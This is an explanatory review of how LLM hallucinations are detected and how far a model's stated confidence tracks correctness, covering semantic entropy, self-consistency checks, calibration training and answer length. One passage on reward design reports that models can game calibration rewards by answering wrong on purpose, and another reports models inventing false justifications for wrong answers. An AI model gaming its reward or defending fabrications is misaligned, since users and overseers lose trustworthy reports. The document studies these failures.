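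5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose a man studied chemistry in Leeds and later joined the navy, according to a biography. The first step would separate his studies from his naval career. One question about his studies might be which subject he took. If the new answers are "chemistry", "law" and "history", that part of the biography looks fabricated. Asking about the subject directly avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with silence, because it doesn't matter whether another biography of the man would have mentioned the subject.

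They tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers labelled false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives that relied on GPT-4's own judgment: asking it directly whether a claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True). The result is encouraging, but 45 false claims from one model are a small sample.

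The procedure requires 18 new answers for every claim, or 2,700 for all 150. It also introduces errors. Farquhar and colleagues found no faults in how the text was split, but they say the main source of errors was that some questions missed the point of the claim. If a question is too vague, the answers can vary even though the model has learned the fact.

They also set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". Some claims got high scores this way because GPT-4 declined to answer, without any disagreement between samples, much like the missing author lists in the invented-references study.

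### Scoring single facts

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence one score, even if the sentence contains several facts and only one is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reduces each sentence to triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure) and scores each triple separately. A language model first lists the people, things and relations in the original answer, then uses that list to write the triples. It uses the same list, with a few additions, for every sample, so that the same fact is more likely to be written the same way.

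The simplest score for a fact f is the share of samples that lack it:

H(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / (number of samples)

A fact that appears in 5 of 20 samples scores 0.75. In another version, a language model reads each full sample and judges whether it supports the fact, much as in SelfCheckGPT. Sawczyn and colleagues score a whole sentence by taking either the average or the highest of its facts' scores. Taking the highest worked better, which makes sense because one false fact makes a sentence false.

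Scoring single facts did not improve the results for whole sentences on the GPT-3 biographies. FactSelfCheck's best version had an AUC-PR of 92.45, compared with 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT's yes/no score, when both used the same Llama model as the judge. For single facts, FactSelfCheck reached 93.41, SelfCheckGPT 86.18 and random scores 65.79. SelfCheckGPT does not score single facts, so each fact took the score of its sentence, which put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. The labels for the 5,488 facts were also less reliable than human ones, because GPT-4o assigned them by comparing the facts with Wikipedia.

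The finer scores were more useful for corrections. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies from its own knowledge. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual, compared with 25% when it was given a list of suspect sentences and 31% when it was given a list of suspect facts. Most sentences were still wrong, which is unsurprising because knowing that a fact is suspect doesn't supply the right one.

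### When the grouping goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues report a grouping error in their own results. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the reference answer was 1998. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method put them into separate groups. Strictly, this follows the entailment test, because the full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date. The entropy was therefore high, and the method flagged a correct answer. If ten samples split evenly in this way, the score would be 0.69 nats, the same as for an even split between two different years.

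Extra details can cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a test with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. A short answer doesn't imply the details added in a long one, so the samples were split into separate groups and the entropy came close to its maximum. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample and group those. The high entropy was still partly justified, because the replies contained fabrications in details that nobody had asked for.

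Hoche and colleagues measured how likely such splits are. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, for example "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Common NLI models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. General-purpose text encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison, made the opposite mistake. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed in the key fact, because the rest of the wording was the same.

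Hoche and colleagues then trained a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They collected answers that Llama-3.1-8B had given to the same question, and another model labelled each answer right or wrong. Two right answers to a question must mean the same thing, and a right answer must differ in meaning from a wrong one, so the labels showed which pairs to use as examples of same and different meaning. When they used the trained model to form the groups and left the entropy formula unchanged, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets. Across seven methods that compare samples, switching to the trained model improved results in 120 of 126 tests.

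The gains were largest for short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 0.488 to 0.719 on another set, WebQuestions, where the signal had been no better than chance with the original grouping. Bad grouping can therefore hide disagreement between the samples. These low starting points are consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' 0.790, because the models differed and GPT-3.5 had done most of the earlier grouping.

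Unlike semantic entropy, the new comparison model needs labelled answers. It was trained on thousands of judgments of right and wrong, though on different questions. Its training data also included no pairs of wrong answers, which matter most when a model is fabricating answers. Hoche and colleagues report that it still groups identical wrong answers together.

A looser test of meaning would fix the BSkyB case, and several researchers use one. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equal if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. *VISTA* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, has its judge ignore differences in level of detail.

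A loose test for matching answers can put contradictory answers in the same group. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". The year is compatible with both dates, but the dates contradict each other. VISTA compares all pairs and groups any answers connected by a chain of matches, so it would probably treat all three as one answer. Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group is safe if the test requires equal meaning, but with a loose test the result depends on the order of the samples. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group, but if "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts a new group.

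Wrong merges also occur in practice. *Anchor and Check* (2026) tested disagreement scores on short trivia answers, first with plain string matching and then with an NLI model. The NLI model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every agreement-based method. Of the 200 merged pairs inspected, 8% were clearly wrong. For answers of one or two words, matching strings after tidying up capitals and punctuation may be good enough.

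No grouping is correct for every purpose. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, had a single language model sort all the answers to a question at once and told it to group answers that recommended the same drug or class of drugs. A pharmacist choosing between two drugs of one class would want them in separate groups. The study notes that several groupings can be valid, depending on how abstractly the answers are read. Human judgment is therefore also an imperfect standard, but it is a useful check on automatic grouping. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand and found their entailment test correct in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment methods agreed with a human's grouping on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs.

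The yes/no score works poorly when the unit of comparison is too large, as with whole solutions to mathematics problems. Muhammed and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition problems, 137 of which were fully correct, comparing each whole solution with four others. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AUC-PR for finding correct solutions was 24.26, compared with 74.11 for finding factual sentences in the biographies. Part of the drop is because correct solutions were rarer than factual sentences (14% against 27%). But whole solutions are also hard to compare, because two correct ones can reach the same number by different routes, and a wrong one can share most of its steps with a right one. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this difficulty but miss faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

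### From a score to a warning

None of these scores is a probability that an answer is false. A semantic entropy of 1.42 nats doesn't give a percentage chance of error, and a SelfCheckGPT score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four in five such sentences are wrong. To use a score as a warning, someone has to choose a threshold.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. They first collect calibration questions that the model answers reliably and compute a disagreement score for each. For a new question, they work out how unusual its score would be among them:

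p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

If 4 of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With a single score and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the program would flag the new question.

The method can also combine several scores, such as semantic entropy and a measure of shared wording. Each score gets its own p, and the thresholds become stricter because more scores give more chances of a false alarm. With four scores and a 10% rate, the program flags the question if the smallest p is at most about 0.012. It also does so if the two smallest are both at most 0.024, the three smallest at most 0.036, or all four at most 0.048. (The full formula includes a small safety margin that lowers these thresholds slightly.)

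The guarantee limits how often the program flags questions like those in the calibration set, but it doesn't ensure that the program catches any particular share of fabrications. Building the set requires reference answers. Li and colleagues included a question only if at least 18 of 20 samples resembled the reference, so the set leaves out questions that the model usually, but not always, gets right. The samples disagree more on those questions, so the rate of false alarms could be well above the chosen rate.

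## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

A statement such as "I am 95% sure" looks like the probability that the answer is right, which a disagreement score is not. The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of the reply. Suppose that after "I am" it puts 60% of its probability on "95", 25% on "90" and 15% on "80". A user who asks once will probably see 95, but another sample could give 80 for the same answer. Nothing in this process requires the number to match how often the model is right, or any quantity inside the model.

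A model first learns to continue text that people wrote, so by default it presumably uses confidence percentages as people do, and people probably write "95% sure" more often than "35% sure". There is little direct evidence for this explanation, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how closely a model's stated confidence can follow its training text. Cacioli fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on trivia answers with confidence figures attached. About 85% of those figures were either 5% or 95%. Afterwards, the model gave one of those two figures for 992 of 1,000 new questions.

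A model usually states its confidence after its answer, so the answer is part of the input when it gives the rating. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own previous answer, then asks for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-step prompt with two small models, but replaced each wrong answer with the correct one before asking for the rating. In some cases the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one, but in others the rating rose or barely changed.

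The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tried 11 versions of a confidence prompt that encouraged different levels of confidence. For some questions, the same model stated more than 75% with one version and less than 25% with another. *DirEAG* (2026) notes that the number can also depend on whether the prompt asks for it directly, asks for several candidate answers or asks for reasoning first. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and found that how well stated confidence performed varied strongly between settings.

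### Stated confidence, token probability and P(True)

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three numbers. Stated confidence is the number the model writes. The token probability of an answer combines the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, by either multiplying or averaging them. P(True) comes from another prompt, which shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true or false. Researchers then read the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token.

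Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, traces P(True) to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and computes it as:

P(True) = exp(z_T) / (exp(z_T) + exp(z_F))

Here z_T and z_F are the model's scores for "True" and "False", each pooled with the scores for variants such as "TRUE". If z_T is 2 and z_F is 1, P(True) is about 73%.

| Measure | What the observer reads | Access needed |
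|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | Text only |
| Token probability | The probability of the answer's own words | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the prompt shows the answer | Token probabilities |

Token probability, P(True) and written confidence can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose a model answers "1987" with a token probability of 0.4, has a P(True) of 0.7 and then writes "95%". If "1987" is a single token and the model answers with nothing else, the 0.4 means it would give that year in about 40% of samples. The 0.7 measures how strongly the model favours "True" over "False" when shown that answer. The 95% is one sample from the model's distribution over the numbers it could write.

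Token probability also measures something different when a model reasons before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured it for a model that wrote out its reasoning and then repeated its conclusion in a separate answer field. The model had usually chosen its answer during the reasoning, so the words in the answer field were highly probable whether or not they were right. The token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.72), but they were far too high as estimates of accuracy.

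### Asking a model to check its own answer

P(True) is a form of self-verification, in which a model judges an answer it has just given. Phalod tested whether this extra step improves on the probabilities the model had already assigned to the possible answers. The test used five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

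For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC rose from 0.555 with length-averaged answer probabilities to 0.886 with P(True). If a program accepts answers one by one, starting with the most confident, using P(True) instead of answer probabilities lowers its average error rate along the way from 0.364 to 0.143. P(True) also brought substantial improvements for two other models on these questions.

The results on TruthfulQA were much weaker. Qwen-7B's AUROC improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and three of the five models did worse with P(True) than without it. TinyLlama, the smallest, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so P(True) tended to be higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. The wording of the check also mattered. All the figures above use the standard wording, which lowered Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.611 to 0.548. When the prompt described the task as an audit, the AUROC rose to 0.620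 instead.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that a model which has learned a misconception will also tend to judge it true, though Phalod does not treat the two question sets as a clean test of that explanation. Phalod also found that adding up the token probabilities, instead of averaging them by length, often gave a stronger score without the extra step. Because the models chose between fixed options, they could not invent a name or a date, so the results are only indirect evidence about fabricated answers.

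### Why so many answers get nearly 100%

According to Damani and colleagues, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that models were still often overconfident, according to *DirEAG*. All three studies used models that are now several generations old.

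Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers when a prompt just asks for a percentage. Before any further training, Gemma 3 4B stated this level of confidence on 97.7% of a set of trivia questions, but only 57.2% of its answers were right.

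With such a ceiling, stated confidence can barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them wrong, and states 100% for 98 of them. Even if the other two are both wrong, 96% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are ties, and the AUROC is only 0.52. Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its token probabilities at the start of the reply did better, at 0.701, and a simple classifier that used its internal state reached 0.837 in the best of six versions. The model's computations therefore contained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence did.

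The ceiling also appears in larger models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. More than 98% of its ratings were exactly 100. All four models in that part of the study answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. When Kumaran asked the same model to choose from ten verbal ratings instead, the answers varied enough to analyse, so part of the ceiling comes from the format of the request.

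Instruction tuning probably also raises stated confidence. Miao and Ungar found that Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence across four sets of questions was 45% to 52% before instruction tuning and about 88% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages rose from 60% to 67% before tuning to about 88% after it.

Kumaran's results also show that stated confidence does not always score poorly. In four models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68). Among models that reasoned first, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that such a model's uncertainty is spread over its whole line of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures only a small part of it.

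### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

A model's stated confidence carries some information about error if the model's internal state differs between facts it has learned and guesses, and that difference affects which number it writes. This is true even though the model samples the number from a distribution over tokens. It samples its answers in the same way, and the answer "Paris" can still carry information about the capital of France.

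Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, provide the most detailed evidence of such a link. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and asked whether the model forms its confidence only when the prompt requests a rating, or forms it while finishing the answer and retrieves it later. A model's computation at one token can draw only on the text up to that point, so at the line break directly after the answer, the model has not yet processed the request for a rating.

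They intervened on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each token and in each of its successive layers:

- Adding the typical difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect.
- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same.
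- Preventing the final position, where the model produces its rating, from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

The model therefore seems to form an assessment by the end of its answer and at least partly use it later. The last of these effects is modest, and it did not appear with a longer prompt, where the information may have passed through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main way the model produces the number, but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, although one of the interventions worked less well there.

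The model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

### Correctness or readiness to commit?

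Kumaran's later study suggests that some of the additional material might concern whether the model would stand by its answer. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step. A later prompt showed the model its answer and let it either pass the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of eight models with different questions, prompts and rating formats.

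This gap could arise even if the rating were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly even if they didn't always match which answers were correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probability could predict and examined the remainder. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49, about chance).

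Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. This conclusion assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is more doubtful for the models that reasoned first, but measurements inside Gemma 4 31B also support it. A classifier that read the activations just after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. A stated 95% can therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is true even when it reflects a real internal state.

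Miao and Ungar also separate accuracy from stated confidence, by comparing directions in a model's activations. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation, and the weighted sum of the activations can track a property of the question or answer. In the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, one direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 samples (a correlation of 0.80), and another tracked its stated confidence. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

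This shows that the two directions differ, but accuracy and stated confidence could still be related. Activations are often correlated, so two perpendicular sets of weights can give correlated results. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also had the model give this confidence rating without answering the question, so the rating was a forecast, not an assessment of a particular answer.

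Using a second way of measuring the directions, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. A negative cosine means that activations typical of high confidence tend to point away from those typical of high accuracy. Miao and Ungar suggest that solving the problem interferes with the rating. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate step, though the measurements come from fairly small models.

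The researchers also changed the stated number directly by moving the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along the confidence direction. This shifted its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as little as 18% or as much as 86%, without adding any information about the problems. When they instead estimated the model's accuracy from its activations and adjusted the stated number to match, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a better-calibrated number, but the model did not use it by default.

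### Components that inflate the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, they selected cases where replacing a confident wrong answer with the right one sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers. They then compared the two versions to trace which connections between components contributed to that preference.

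Researchers isolated 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones in the four settings they tested. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many of them appeared across different sets of questions. This suggests that at least some overconfidence comes from a general tendency to write high numbers rather than from a separate misjudgment of each answer.

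Suppressing ten of the components lowered the calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.295 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence. Even an error as low as Llama's doesn't show that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% for every answer would have a calibration error of 0.

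The Brier score helps to check for this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always states 20% would score 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²). Llama scored 0.161 after the change, which is what we would expect if its accuracy was near 20% and it gave almost every answer the same low number. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error of 0.063 but lowered the Brier score to 0.146. If accuracy was near 20%, a score below 0.16 would require the stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

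### Training a model to report its chance of being right

Developers can also change a model's stated confidence through training. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflected how often it answered correctly across ten samples. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

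Cacioli preregistered a plan to use only questions for which the most common answer was right. The targets for these questions were nearly all high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then departed from the plan and included all the questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When the same targets were randomly reassigned to different questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question.

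The trained model's stated confidence worked more like a pass-or-fail judgement than a probability. Answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those with 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points. Wrong answers in the training data probably don't explain the fall, because accuracy dropped by about as much in the version that excluded them.

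Cacioli describes the targets as "self-consistency", but they measure correctness rather than agreement. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, they agree completely, but their target is 5%. Setting the targets therefore requires the reference answers. The ten-sample signal also measures correctness, so the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for it is not a score for cross-sample disagreement. It mostly shows that questions the model got right in all ten samples, or in none, tended to have the same result on another attempt.

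Damani and colleagues built calibration into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no reason to report a low chance of success. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

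reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10%, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

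They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
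| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. On six datasets not used in training, the separation was nearly as good, but the calibration error was still 0.21. Asking the model trained for correctness to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

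If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily relative to the reward for a correct answer, a model can do better by getting a question wrong on purpose. For example, when the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem and finds that models exploit some of the others in practice.

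Some rewards that are safe in this sense penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In theory, all rewards that penalise both should lead to the same honest number. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, however, the models' stated confidence tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. The number a user sees can therefore depend on the developer's choice of reward formula as well as on what the model has learned.

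*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, but takes account of the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced Llama-3-8B's average overconfidence from 52 to 4.5 percentage points. This was mainly because the model gave low confidence to more of its wrong answers, rather than lowering its confidence equally on every answer. The paper's explanation is that training strengthened the link between the model's existing internal uncertainty and the number it writes.

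### What "just sampled text" establishes

A model generates a stated confidence such as "95%" token by token, so the number may not be a calibrated probability or reflect how the model reached its answer. It needs outside evidence, just as a date in the answer would. That evidence has to come from tests of the same model with a similar prompt, rating format and kind of question, because changing any of these can change how well the number predicts whether the answer is correct.

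The argument can't show that the number is worthless, because it applies equally to true answers. Whether stated confidence carries information is an empirical question. It carries very little when small instruction-tuned models are simply asked for a percentage. It can be useful when models have been trained with a calibration reward, though these models have learned to predict how often answers like theirs matched the reference answers during training.

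Repeated sampling can partially check a model's stated confidence without reference answers. If one sample gives 1987 with 90% confidence and another gives 1991 with 80%, at least one of those percentages is too high, because only one year can be right. For each question, Damani and colleagues added up a model's average confidence in each different answer it gave. For the model trained with RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than for the model trained only for correctness. The check can expose overconfidence only when the samples disagree. If every sample gives the same false year with 95% confidence, the total is 95%, so the check does not detect the error.

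## Are longer and more detailed answers more likely to be made up?

A reader can see a reply's length and detail without asking the model anything further, but the two are separate properties. Detail means specific content that someone could check, such as names, dates and figures. "Grimsby, 1909" is short but detailed, while a long paragraph about a racer's passion for motorcycles may contain nothing checkable.

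### Why a made-up answer can be full of detail

A model produces a false date in the same way as a true one, so invented details are no harder to produce. *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (2023) gives the example of Freddie Frith, a motorcycle racer. A model wrote that he was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. He was actually born in Grimsby in 1909 and began racing in 1930. The false version is as detailed as the true one, since both give one place and two years.

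Some kinds of text also normally include specific details. A biography usually opens with a date and place of birth, and a citation needs an author, a title and a year. Leaving these details out would often make the text less typical, even when the model hasn't learned them.

An early error can lead a model to make up more, because it writes each sentence to fit the text before it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. They asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so they answered before working through the problem. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4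 only 17%, and both models gave a justification with every wrong answer.

GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Asked about 13 in a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them in a separate session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So most of these details fitted an answer the model had already given, rather than coming from missing knowledge.

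Both models are several generations old. Asking them to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, but when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a precise detail can be weak evidence for the answer it supports. It can't show that wrong answers are more detailed than right ones, because the researchers chose questions for which a wrong answer would need a specific claim to support it. For example, a model that wrongly calls a prime number composite can list factors, but it would have none to list if it correctly called the number prime.

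### How errors add up in a long answer

Long answers are more likely to contain an error even if the model is no more prone to invention when it writes them. If each claim has a probability e of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | 1% of claims false | 5% of claims false |
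|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

In the right-hand column, each claim in the 50-claim answer is exactly as reliable as the claim in the one-claim answer. The long answer is worse only if a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong, which is how many studies label answers.

This alone can make length look like a good detector. Suppose half of a model's answers contain 5 claims and half contain 20, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false. About 74% of the answers with an error would be long, compared with 32% of the answers without one. Length would then have an AUROC of 0.71, although claims in long answers are no more likely to be false than claims in short ones.

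The effect is weaker when errors cluster in some of the answers. If a quarter of the answers have an error rate of 20% per claim and the rest have no errors, the average is still 5%, but only about 25% of the 20-claim answers would contain an error, instead of 64%.

Longer answers can also contain a higher share of false claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to describe 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They requested lengths from 100 to 500 words and kept the rest of the prompt the same. A program split each description into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google results. The share of false claims rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500 for people, and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects.

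The program agreed with human judgments on 89% of a sample of 786 claims, so its error rate is larger than the differences it measured. But its errors probably affect short and long descriptions about equally, which would leave the trend intact. This experiment is the cleanest evidence that length itself matters, because the researchers changed only the requested length. The effect was modest, at least for one model writing about subjects that mostly have plenty of coverage.

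Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which the model starts with the facts it has learned best and has to use less certain ones as it continues. Consistent with this, accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. The amount of text already in the context made no difference.

They also tested whether early errors cause later ones. They changed a fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left unchanged. This need not contradict the snowballing study, because GPT-4o could continue the biography without defending the wrong birthday, whereas a model that has to explain its wrong answer about a prime number must defend it.

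False claims tend to appear next to each other. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between whether one claim was false and whether the next one was, and called the effect weak. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a stronger pattern that grows with model size. With the largest model tested, a claim was 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was 1.71.

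These findings agree more closely than they appear to. If 9% of claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim has about an 18% chance of being false if it follows a false one and 8% if it follows a true one, a ratio of about 2.2. Neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a subject, and the model may have learned little about that part, so neither figure shows that one error causes the next.

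### Length as a warning sign in radiology and finance

Some studies report a much stronger link between length and error, but the task often varies with the length. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six models that process images. One prompt asked for a description of everything visible, another for a yes-or-no answer about one finding with a brief explanation, and the third for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). Replies with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the others. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782.

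Much of this comes from the prompts. Yes-or-no replies averaged about 300 characters, and 21% to 65% of them contained an error, depending on the model. Diagnoses averaged nearly 1,900 characters, and the five models that generate free text made errors in 97% to 99% of them. A request for possible conditions invites the model to name some that the patient doesn't have.

Wang and Li also report the AUROC for each prompt separately:

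| Prompt | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 0.789 |
| Open description | 0.645 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.449 |

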